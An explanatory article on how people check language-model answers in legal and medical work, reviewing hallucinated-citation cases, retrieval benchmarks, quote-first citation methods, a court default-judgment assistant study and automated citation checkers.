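# Tools that help people check language model answers in law and other high-stakes work

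## Why language model answers are hard to check

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, trained on an enormous amount of existing text. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Lawyers use these programs to research cases and draft briefs, and clinicians and public officials use them on patient records and benefit claims. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026, in which 96% reported using AI on the job, up from 80% the summer before.

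Anyone who acts on an answer needs a way to judge it, and many tools now help with this. Some attach citations, check them automatically, or trace a sentence to its source. Others show the model's reasoning or part of its internal state, estimate its confidence, or log what it did. These tools do different jobs, and much of the confusion about them comes from assuming that a tool that does well on one job will do well on another.

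### How a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or a fragment of one. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, appends it and runs the model again. None of these steps involves checking finished sentences against the facts. The probabilities depend on billions of stored numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts real text well. A later round of training, based on people's ratings of sample answers, makes the model more likely to produce replies that people find helpful.

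Legal citations have a rigid form (two parties, a volume, a reporter, a page, a court, a year), and a model trained on a great many of them can fill in that form whether or not the case exists. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) describes such systems as putting fluency ahead of factual accuracy. Fluent output is often right, because true statements are common in the training text, and that makes the errors harder to catch. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, an LLRX article for law librarians, points out that an invented citation can have the same authoritative tone as a real one. A statement in a model's answer that is false, or that its cited source does not support, is usually called a hallucination.

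Users, and largely developers too, cannot see why a language model gave a particular answer. This is known as the black-box problem. A developer can print out every number stored in a model and still not learn the reason from them. In law, commercial secrecy adds to the problem. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested research tools from the two dominant legal publishers but could not determine whether errors came from gaps in the databases or from poor searching, because the companies disclose neither their statutory databases nor their search algorithms. Publishers could disclose both, but the model itself would still be opaque.

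### Mata v. Avianca and the cases since

In the best-known failure, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply to a motion to dismiss an injury claim against an airline. They cited at least six decisions that no court had issued and quoted invented passages from them. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the two lawyers filed what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks). In June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fabricated opinion.

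Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves. Judges have made similar errors. Gultekin-Várkonyi reports that a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an entire opinion in July 2025 because it contained fabricated quotations and misdescribed rulings. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

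Charlotin's database includes cases where a court finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where the court left the use of AI unconfirmed. It omits invented citations that nobody noticed, so the total is a minimum. The total also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes the cases as still growing, based on an October count of 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026. By Robert's quarterly figures, though, the total is growing more slowly: 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth. The latest counts may rise as more decisions come to light. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is modest, all things considered, and credits the decline mostly to better models and tools. But *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of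 eight ChatGPT generations in which invented citations did not consistently decline.

Even if language models invented fewer cases, errors about real cases would remain, and these are harder to notice. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an example, *U.S. v. Farris*. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared using CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. The authorities in the brief were real, but some of the quotations were false and the arguments were misleading. The court held that citing real cases did not absolve the lawyer.

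### Four questions about one answer

Looking up the case names would have exposed the problem in the *Mata* brief but not the one in the *Farris* brief. So it helps to separate four questions a user may have: whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the conclusion is right, and why the model gave that conclusion.

Suppose a lawyer asks whether a landlord who misses the deadline for returning a tenant's deposit must repay all of it, and the model answers yes and cites a state appeals decision. The lawyer can search a court database and learn in seconds whether the decision exists. Checking whether it supports the answer takes longer, because the lawyer has to read the decision and judge whether a careful reader of it would accept the answer. If the court ordered full repayment only because the landlord in that case had acted in bad faith, the decision does not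 support an unqualified yes. The answer could also be wrong even if the decision supports it, because the legislature may have changed the rule since, or right even if the decision does not support it, under a statute that the model never cited.

None of this explains why the model wrote yes. A source influences a statement only if removing it would have changed what the model wrote. If an engineer deletes the decision from the model's input, runs the question again and gets the same answer, the decision had no influence. The yes may have come from a study guide in the training data. If the model had added that it drew its conclusion from the court's holding, the sentence would have sounded sensible and might have been legally correct, but it would not have been a faithful explanation, which names the factors that actually caused the answer. A judge ruling on the deposit can often do without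 a faithful explanation, but an official who suspects that a tool keeps favouring landlords needs one.

| Question | Tools that address it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Links and look-ups in a trusted database | Whether the source bears on the claim |
| Does it support the claim? | Quoted passages; programs that compare a claim with its source | Whether other law overrides the source |
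| Is the conclusion right? | Independent research; confidence signals, which give odds at best | Why the model reached it |
| Why did the model write it? | Methods that trace an answer to source text; written reasoning; displays of internal state | Whether the answer is right |

Audit logs apply to all four rows because they preserve the material someone would need to ask any of these questions later.

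Support is harder to judge in law than the deposit example suggests. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that whether an authority supports a claim depends on its wording and on jurisdiction, date, forum and procedural stage. Practitioners also encounter simpler failures. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking the Westlaw or Lexis AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer might describe a split among the state's courts and cite a case for one side, but the case would not contain what the answer attributed to it.

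### Retrieval, and the first independent test of it

The publishers' main remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which the system searches a document collection and the model answers from the passages found. A model working alone may make up a plausible year for an obscure case, whereas with RAG it can read the year from the database record. This substantially reduces invented cases. But search software ranks passages largely by similarity of wording, while the authority of a legal text depends on which court issued it, when, and whether a later court overruled it. Even when the search finds a good passage, the model can misread it.

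The publishers nonetheless advertised the remedy in strong terms, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims. The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and preregistered the study on 22 March 2024, publicly filing the questions and the plan before seeing any results so that they could not later pick questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. That spring, the researchers ran the questions on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 without any document search.

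Graders with legal training marked each answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then marked each correct answer as grounded, misgrounded or ungrounded. For example, a correct answer might say that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. That answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. Incorrect and misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations, while refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. An additional grader, working only from the written criteria, re-marked 48 answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time.

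Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw on 33%, and Ask Practical Law AI on just over one in six. Practical Law also gave incomplete answers 62% of the time. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to the figures LLRX reproduces. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, but direct answers from Westlaw and Practical Law were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's rate was high partly because its answers were long, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer.

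Lexis+ AI presented one rule as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a real case by somebody else. Westlaw's answers sometimes stated the opposite of what a court had held, and sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product suppressed citations carrying a warning flag. If so, a design meant to keep out bad law removed the citations readers needed to check the statements most likely to be wrong.

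LexisNexis disputed the findings. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Legal Dive, a trade news site, that the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. He said the promise of hallucination-free citations referred to linked citations, whose sources users can open, and that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation. He added that a newer version, released in late April 2024, dealt with many of the problems. Thomson Reuters also cited lower internal figures. Pfeifer's explanation partly defends the advertising, but it promises only that the source exists, and the study mostly found answers that were wrong or not supported by their sources. LexisNexis did not publish the data behind its lower rate with its reply. In a separate statement, LexisNexis (2024) quoted the study's finding that Ask Practical Law AI, when it did respond, hallucinated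 more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

The study has two limits that matter more than the vendors' objections. First, the researchers deliberately chose hard questions to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, so the 17% and 33% figures do not estimate how often an ordinary query fails. Second, they tested old versions of the tools, which, as LLRX points out, predate both LexisNexis's Protégé and the August 2025 release of CoCounsel. The underlying language models have also advanced several generations since then.

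### Later tests

There is little newer independent evidence on the same companies. In July 2025, the benchmarking firm Vals AI tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The legal products scored 78% to 81%, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and a comparison group of lawyers scored 69%. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had not opted in, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025), and a third large platform, vLex, withdrew before publication. Thomson Reuters has since evaluated its own product, CoCounsel, on 50 complex tasks. Alexander (2026) presents that evaluation on the company's behalf in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveyed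 the independent studies and found that they appear slowly and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time.

The closest thing to a retest is a study by Afane and colleagues, published in March 2026, which shares a senior author with the earlier study. They tested the two publishers' tools for surveying the law of all fifty states on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, using an answer key that US Department of Labor lawyers had compiled. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool scored 58%, Lexis+ AI scored 64%, and the researchers' own system, STARA, scored 83%.

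The two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but only half of its yes answers were right. Lexis+ AI found 29% of the provisions, and 69% of its yes answers were right. The answers from Lexis+ AI also depended on how the user ran the search. Switching from a fifty-state survey to three states at a time changed 12 answers in a sample of 24 questions.

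These scores aren't comparable with the 2024 rates, because the test covered one field of law and a different product feature, and it scored only whether the answer was right. Westlaw's tool also accepted no more than 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. The answer key was incomplete too. Of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, 135 turned out to be real provisions that the government lawyers had missed, and counting them raised its score to 92%. The researchers did not fully correct the commercial tools' scores in this way. Westlaw's tool had produced 596 apparent false alarms, in long answers that mixed relevant and irrelevant sources, and the researchers judged it impractical to check them all. In a sample of 47, only 5 proved right, which suggests that a full correction would not have raised Westlaw's score much.

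## Citations and quoted passages

A developer can get a language model to cite its sources in two ways. The simpler way is to have the model write the answer and the citations together. The software gives the model a question and several numbered documents, and the model adds a document's number after each sentence. It predicts those numbers the same way it predicts words, so it can cite a document that doesn't contain the fact in the sentence. Each number also usually refers to a whole document, so a lawyer may have to read an entire opinion to check one sentence.

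The other way is to collect quotes first. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) does this in three steps. First, the model copies out passages that bear on the question, and a program drops any it can't find in the documents. The model then sorts the remaining passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer. Finally, it writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group of passages, which serve as the sentence's citation.

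A search like this would have caught the false quotations in the *Farris* brief, because a program can't find invented words in a real opinion. But it doesn't test whether the model's own sentence follows from the quote. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, therefore uses a program to test whether each quote is verbatim and a language model to judge whether the quotes fully support the claim.

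### Scoring citations

Researchers mostly score citations with one of two fractions. The first is the share of an answer's statements that the cited sources fully support. The second is the share of citations that support the statement they follow. Suppose a model answers a tenant's question in four sentences, and a reader checks each one against its source:

| Statement | Cited source | What the source contains | Full support? |
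|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days. | State statute | The 30-day deadline | Yes |
| A landlord who misses the deadline must repay all of it and pay the tenant's legal fees. | Appeals decision | Full repayment, but nothing on fees | No |
| The tenant must first ask for the money in writing. | State statute | The written request | Yes |
| Most landlords settle before trial. | None | – | No |

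Two of the four statements have full support, which is 50%. Two of the three citations support their statement, which is 67%.

Both scores depend on how strictly the reader judges the second row. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, tells its judge to mark a source as partial support if it supports only one component of a claim. A reader who accepted the appeals decision would raise the scores to 75% and 100%. The model could also reach 100% on the second measure by leaving out the citation to the appeals decision, which would not improve the answer. A system that rarely cites anything can therefore score highly on this measure.

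Neither fraction measures truth, so *CompareDR* asks separately whether the original citation supports a claim and whether all the available evidence does.

Quoting before writing had mixed results by the first measure. Slobodkin and colleagues used Google's Gemini model and asked people to judge whether each sentence was fully supported. On question answering, 94.4% of sentences passed when the model quoted first, against 87.6% when it wrote and cited together. On summaries of several documents, quoting first did worse, at 79.9% against 89.3%. About 42% of the 109 sentences that failed were partially supported, and the missing details were often right next to the quoted words. Gemini still had the text around each quote while it wrote, and sometimes used it.

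The comparison is a little unfair to the quote-first method, because the other method cited whole documents, which are more likely to contain support for a given sentence. The quote-first citations were on average 45 times shorter, and the time people needed to verify an answer fell from 59 seconds to 35, and a summary from 47 to 22. For a busy lawyer, that saving may matter more than a few points of support, since a reader who finds that a quote gives too little support can still read the text around it. The quote-first method needs several calls to the model, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

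### From a scanned file to a highlighted page

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a trial. Court staff then have to find any defects in the plaintiff's papers, because no opponent will point them out. In California, defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases. The Los Angeles Superior Court sends up to 30,000 debt collection requests a year to its staff. Research attorneys at such courts have a few minutes per case to check about a dozen legal requirements.

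*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* describes the Default Assistant, a tool that Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built at Stanford to help courts review default judgments. They first audited 100 cases in which a California court had granted default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid accounts and sues to collect them. In 37 cases, the court should have required the plaintiff to amend the papers first. In four it should have awarded less, and in another four it should not have granted judgment.

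The Default Assistant collects quotes before writing. Worledge and colleagues cite Slobodkin's study as evidence that this leaves fewer unsupported claims than writing and citing at the same time. The study's question-answering result supports this, but its result on summaries contradicts it, so under the strict rule the citation is only partially supported. Their reference list also gives the wrong subtitle and four wrong co-authors for the study.

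An invented example shows how the tool works. The file has 55 pages, the average length in the researchers' sample. A debt buyer sued on 1 March 2024 and alleged that the debtor last paid in June 2020. California allows four years from the last payment to sue, so the claim looks timely. But an account statement attached to a sworn declaration dates the last payment to June 2019, which would make the claim too late.

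Some pages of the file are scanned images, so optical character recognition (OCR) software turns them into text, keeping the layout of tables and headings. The Default Assistant splits the text at the original page breaks, so that a table stays with its headings, and converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then works through the requirements in small parts. For the time limit, it has to find the date the complaint alleges, then check whether the sworn evidence supports that date and whether the plaintiff sued within four years of it. For each part, it runs a prepared query and retrieves the four or ten best-matching pages, depending on the requirement.

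A language model, GPT-4.1, reads those pages and copies out the quotes and tables it needs. In this file, these would be the sentence in the complaint with the 2020 date and the table in the account statement with the 2019 date. The software searches the file for each quote, ignoring differences in spacing and allowing small differences in wording, and finds tables by searching for their values. It replaces the model's copy with the file's own text and discards anything it can't find.

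GPT-4.1 writes a recommendation only after it receives the quotes and tables that the software found. It marks the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why with numbered citations. If one part fails, the whole requirement fails, so this file gets "Not Satisfied". The reviewer can open a citation to see the original PDF page, usually with the passage highlighted in blue. The reviewer makes the final decision.

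Besides saving time, the highlighted page can also help the reviewer catch OCR errors. On a scanned page, the matching software presumably searches only the OCR text. If OCR misread 2019 as 2020, the wrong date would pass the match, and the reviewer could catch the mistake only by looking at the image of the page. Other errors leave nothing to highlight. If the search fails to retrieve the account statement, the model never receives the 2019 date, although the researchers say such failures were rare during development. When the defect is a missing contract, no quote can prove that it is missing, so the reviewer has to go through the file.

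### The Default Assistant study

Worledge and colleagues tested the tool with 66 law students. They trained the students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups had the same case files and checklist. The analysis covers 217 case evaluations in each group. Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would have produced 792 evaluations, and the paper does not explain the difference. The answer key was the majority answer of three research assistants, who annotated each case independently.

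Students with the assistant were right about a requirement about 93% of the time, compared with 88% without it, a difference of 4.9 percentage points. They also spent 12.6 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. The results varied by requirement. The last column of the table gives recall as the number of real defects the students caught.

| Requirement | Accuracy without → with the assistant | Time saved | Defects caught without → with |
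|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% → 88% | 33% | 32 → 34 of 35 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% → 94% | 30% | 14 → 13 of 17 |
| Debtor's last known address | 86% → 91% | 31% | 18 → 16 of 24 |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 87% → 92% | 19% | 5 → 5 of 9 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% → 98% | 7% | 1 → 1 of 1 |
| Sworn declaration | 96% → 99% | 30% | No defects |
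| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% → 90% | 23% | 11 → 18 of 19 |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first two requirements. The research assistants who wrote the answer key also agreed least on those two, after correcting for chance. The time savings were significant for every requirement except proof of agreement. Recall fell by one defect for the written-off balance and by two for the debtor's address, too few to show that the tool makes reviewers miss defects.

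The last column adds up to 87 of 105 defects caught by students with the assistant, against 81 by students without it. This accounts for only a small part of the overall gain. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, since students working alone rejected many valid filings and students with the assistant rejected far fewer. Court staff seem more likely to accept defective filings than to reject valid ones. In a separate sample of 100 requests, the court rejected none on these requirements, although the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out judgment. A court that rejects almost nothing already has few false alarms, so its gain would have to come from catching more defects, and the evidence for that is weaker. The researchers suggest that their students' readiness to reject filings may have hidden a larger improvement in catching defects.

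The study also can't show how much the citations contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. The group with the assistant saw two extra facts that the AI had picked out of each file, the original creditor and the account number. The published figures suggest that the recommendations alone could account for most of the gain. Without human help, the Default Assistant was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements, by an average of about 4.3 points, so a student who copied every recommendation without reading the quotes would have gained nearly as much as the students who used the assistant.

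Some results suggest that students did more than copy the assistant. Students using it were at least as accurate as the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, so they must have overruled some of its mistakes. On the seventh, whether the request was consistent with the complaint, they scored 90% and the assistant alone scored 93%. Measuring what the citations add would require a third group that sees only the recommendations. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, where staff have more experience than the students but may have as little as four minutes per case.

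### Errors in finished legal work

A separate trial looked at what lawyers care about most, the errors left in the work they hand in. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, had upper-level law students complete realistic assignments with one of two AI tools or with none. Vincent AI, made by the legal publisher vLex, searches legal sources and links its answers to them. OpenAI's o1-preview was a general-purpose model that worked through a problem before answering. Barry (2024), in *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, registered the plan in advance, with six tasks and the tool for each chosen at random. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students from two US law schools took part. (Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from the company that now sells Vincent,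 puts the number at 137.)

The researchers found 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI, 4 in the work done without AI, and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. These counts are not comparable with the error rates that Magesh and colleagues found in raw answers, because the students could correct or remove bad citations before finishing their documents. The 4 hallucinations in the work done without AI also provide a baseline, which tests of software usually lack.

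In its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025), vLex presents the result as Vincent hallucinating less than humans. A difference of one error is too small to support that claim, and the abstract of the *AI-Powered Lawyering* working paper describes the two groups as roughly the same. The gap between 3 and 11 is more convincing, though the total is still small. It fits the view that linked legal sources reduce errors, but the two tools also ran on different models, and Vincent gave students ready-made prompts. Schwarcz and colleagues state that neither OpenAI nor vLex funded the trial, though both gave the students free access.

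LawNext reports that both tools improved quality on four of the six assignments, by 8% to 15% with Vincent and by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. Although o1-preview hallucinated more than Vincent, it also produced deeper legal analysis on three assignments, so a supervising lawyer could receive a better-argued memo that contains more invented material.

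### Research agents

A research agent runs many searches on its own and combines the results into a long report with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on 100 expert-written tasks across 22 fields. A language model split each report into statements paired with the web addresses they cited, removed duplicates, and compared each statement with the text of the cited page. The share of citations that supported their statement, the second measure above, was 78% for OpenAI's agent, 81% for Gemini's, 84% for Grok's and 90% for Perplexity's.

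Even with these percentages, a long report can contain many citations that don't support their statements. Gemini's reports averaged 111 supported citations, so its score of 81% implies roughly 25 unsupported ones per report. As in the tenant example, citing little can also help the score. GPT-4.1 with ordinary web search had only about four supported citations per task but scored 88%, higher than three of the four agents.

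Some of the cited pages probably never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses in outputs collected for the same benchmark. They counted an address as hallucinated if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of it. They found that 13.3% of the addresses from Gemini's agent were hallucinated, compared with 3.5% from OpenAI's. The rate was 10.7% for the two agents together and 4.8% for ordinary models with web search. When they gave three newer models a link checker to use while answering, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were broken, although the checker could not classify some others.

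*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a later benchmark of 100 tasks built from real user requests, with grading criteria that experts wrote for each task. The citation criteria reward references to primary documents, so citing a news article about a ruling may receive no credit, even if the article supports the claim. Perplexity's system had the highest citation quality score, 64.6%, but Perplexity also created the benchmark and drew the tasks from its own users. Claude Opus 4.6 with web search scored 56.2%, Gemini's agent 51.5% and the better of OpenAI's two agents 45.8%.

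The same system scored 90.2% overall on the law tasks, but only about a tenth of the law criteria concern citations. Scores also depend heavily on which language model grades the answers. Perplexity's best system received 70.5% overall from one grader, 50.4% from another and 75.5% from a third, although all three ranked it first. The scores are useful for comparing systems under one grader, but much less useful for estimating how many citations in a report will prove correct. AI companies have since released newer models than the ones in either benchmark.

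A report can have good content and poor citations. *DREAM* (2026) compared three open-source research agents, and all three did very badly on citations. The agent that did best on factuality, writing and reasoning scored under 5 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely tied a claim to a particular source. A reader of its reports would have to repeat much of the research to find out which statements to trust.

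### Medical answers

The largest study of whether cited sources support an answer comes from medicine. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a program, SourceCheckup, and ran it on seven models, using 800 common medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors' independent assessments supported the program's results. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support, and some sources contradicted the statements that cited them. With GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, but nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. The second figure is more relevant to a patient who reads the whole answer.

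Newer models still had trouble supplying references in certain formats. *Med-V1* (2026) separates citations that match no article in the medical database PubMed from citations to real articles that do not even partly support the claim. When the researchers asked for DOIs, the permanent identification codes of journal articles, more than 80% of GPT-4o's citations to real articles gave the claim no support, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5's. A wrong DOI can easily belong to another real article, so a doctor who checks only that the reference exists may miss the error.

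Even a source that fully supports a claim may not be enough for a medical decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) argues that a reader also needs to know whether the source is adequate for the purpose, which depends on the study's design, its date and the kind of patients it covered. A trial in healthy adults can fully support a sentence about a drug's safety and still be a poor guide to treating a frail 85-year-old. Doctors may not always ask whether a source is adequate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice without a supporting citation and 35% of wrong advice with one.

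## Programs that check citations and claims

A program that checks the citations in a legal brief does roughly what a junior lawyer does before filing. It finds each citation and the statement attached to it, looks up the opinion, compares it with the brief, and reports whether they match. Ordinary software can do some of these steps, but the rest need a language model, which may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the brief.

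Liu, Stammbach and Henderson published logs of such a program in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). In one log, a real appeal brief argues that immediate review will not "swallow the final judgment rule" or impose "institutional costs", and cites "Mohawk, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09". The numbers refer to pages 608 and 609 of volume 130 of the *Supreme Court Reporter*, a published series of decisions.

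GPT-5, the model running the program, keeps a list of what it has to verify: the case, the two phrases and the page numbers. It marks each item as pending until it finds evidence. It first looks up "130 S. Ct. 608" in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and finds nothing, apparently because the look-up only accepts the first page of a case. It then tries page 599, where the case begins, and gets *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. It downloads the opinion, finds both phrases and marks them correct. But CourtListener's copy has no page numbers. At step 28 of at most 30, a web search turns up a court committee document that places one of the phrases on page 608. The model leaves the page reference pending and doesn't flag it.

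A tool for lawyers also needs to show each verdict next to the passage it is based on, as the Default Assistant does with its highlighted pages.

### Five kinds of faulty citation

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in court filings into five types. A citation can refer to a case that doesn't exist, or pair one case's name with another case's volume and page. It can give the right case but the wrong page, or quote words that the opinion doesn't contain. It can also misrepresent what the court decided. For example, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact content of a defamatory statement, but the opinion doesn't discuss that rule.

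In the blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the same three researchers explain that a database look-up can catch invented cases and mismatched names, but catching the other errors requires the opinion itself. The table shows the share of each type of error that two AI systems caught in the researchers' test. The paper gives two sets of figures for GPT-5, apparently from different runs.

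| Error | What a checker needs | GPT-5 (main text and blog post) | GPT-5 (appendix) | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Database look-up | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | Database look-up | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Opinion with page numbers | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | Opinion | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented decision | Opinion | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

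Anyone can look up citations for free. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, has a web page that checks one citation at a time and a service for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations, according to Hicks. Some newer tools also try to check whether the cited source supports the claim. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source program, Mellea-LRC, that its developers tried on 26 real filings containing false citations. The program takes about eight minutes per document, but the announcement doesn't give the share of false citations the program found.

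None of the five types covers a real, accurately described case that a later court has overruled. Finding such cases requires a citator, a database of how later courts have treated each decision. The established citators come with paid subscriptions, and the Free Law Project is still building a free one. Ambrogi (2026), in *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite*, reports that the legal technology company Filevine has launched an AI citator and a brief checker. Filevine's chief executive says they perform at least as well as the leading citators from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, but this claim needs independent testing.

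### LePhantomCite

The figures in the table come from LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 of them from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half. The other 300 are statements of what a case decided, written by language models for an earlier study. The researchers checked these against Westlaw and found only 42 correct. The full set has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty.

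On the 390 texts set aside for testing, GPT-5 found 63.1% of the errors without search tools and 82.8% with them, but only 47.6% of its flags with search tools were real errors. Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic running on the newer model Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were real errors. A lawyer about to sign a brief would probably accept GPT-5's extra false alarms to miss fewer errors, but a clerk screening hundreds of filings might not.

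Some of GPT-5's misses had little to do with law. It reached the 30-step limit on 36.7% of the texts, often after repeating failed searches. It also found more than ten mistakes by the briefs' human authors, including a citation to volume 216 of a reporter instead of volume 276.

The perfect score on invented cases is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made sure the citations were false by using reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A model drafting a brief is more likely to invent a case in a real reporter or give it a number that looks like a Westlaw number. An invented Westlaw number is especially hard to catch because a free database also lacks many of the real ones.

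### Case law behind paywalls

About a tenth of the real citations in the briefs were missing from CourtListener, mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A checker that treats missing cases as invented will therefore wrongly flag citations by honest lawyers. On 132 such citations, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as false, GPT-5 25.0%, and Claude Code 10.9%.

The better systems tried other ways to verify citations. When GPT-5 couldn't find an unpublished South Carolina decision, it found another federal court's opinion that cited the decision, and accepted the citation. Claude Code often searched for the case by its content instead of its number. This produced fewer false alarms but left the number unchecked.

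Paying for access solves much of this, but commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query, and the federal courts' own system charges by the page. People representing themselves are the least likely to have a subscription. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII doesn't allow automated agents, so a program can't run that search.

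In the blog post, Liu and colleagues also blame poor access rather than the model's ability for GPT-5's 18.2% on wrong page numbers, because free databases are missing page numbers. A test in which models had the right page suggests that this is only part of the explanation.

### When the model has the page

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and briefs and replaced either the whole case or only the page number. The models read the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, and decided whether the page supported the claim. The 14 configurations included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than most of the models in LePhantomCite.

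The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations in which Verma had substituted an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Even with extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions. Free page numbers would therefore help, but they wouldn't make this kind of check reliable.

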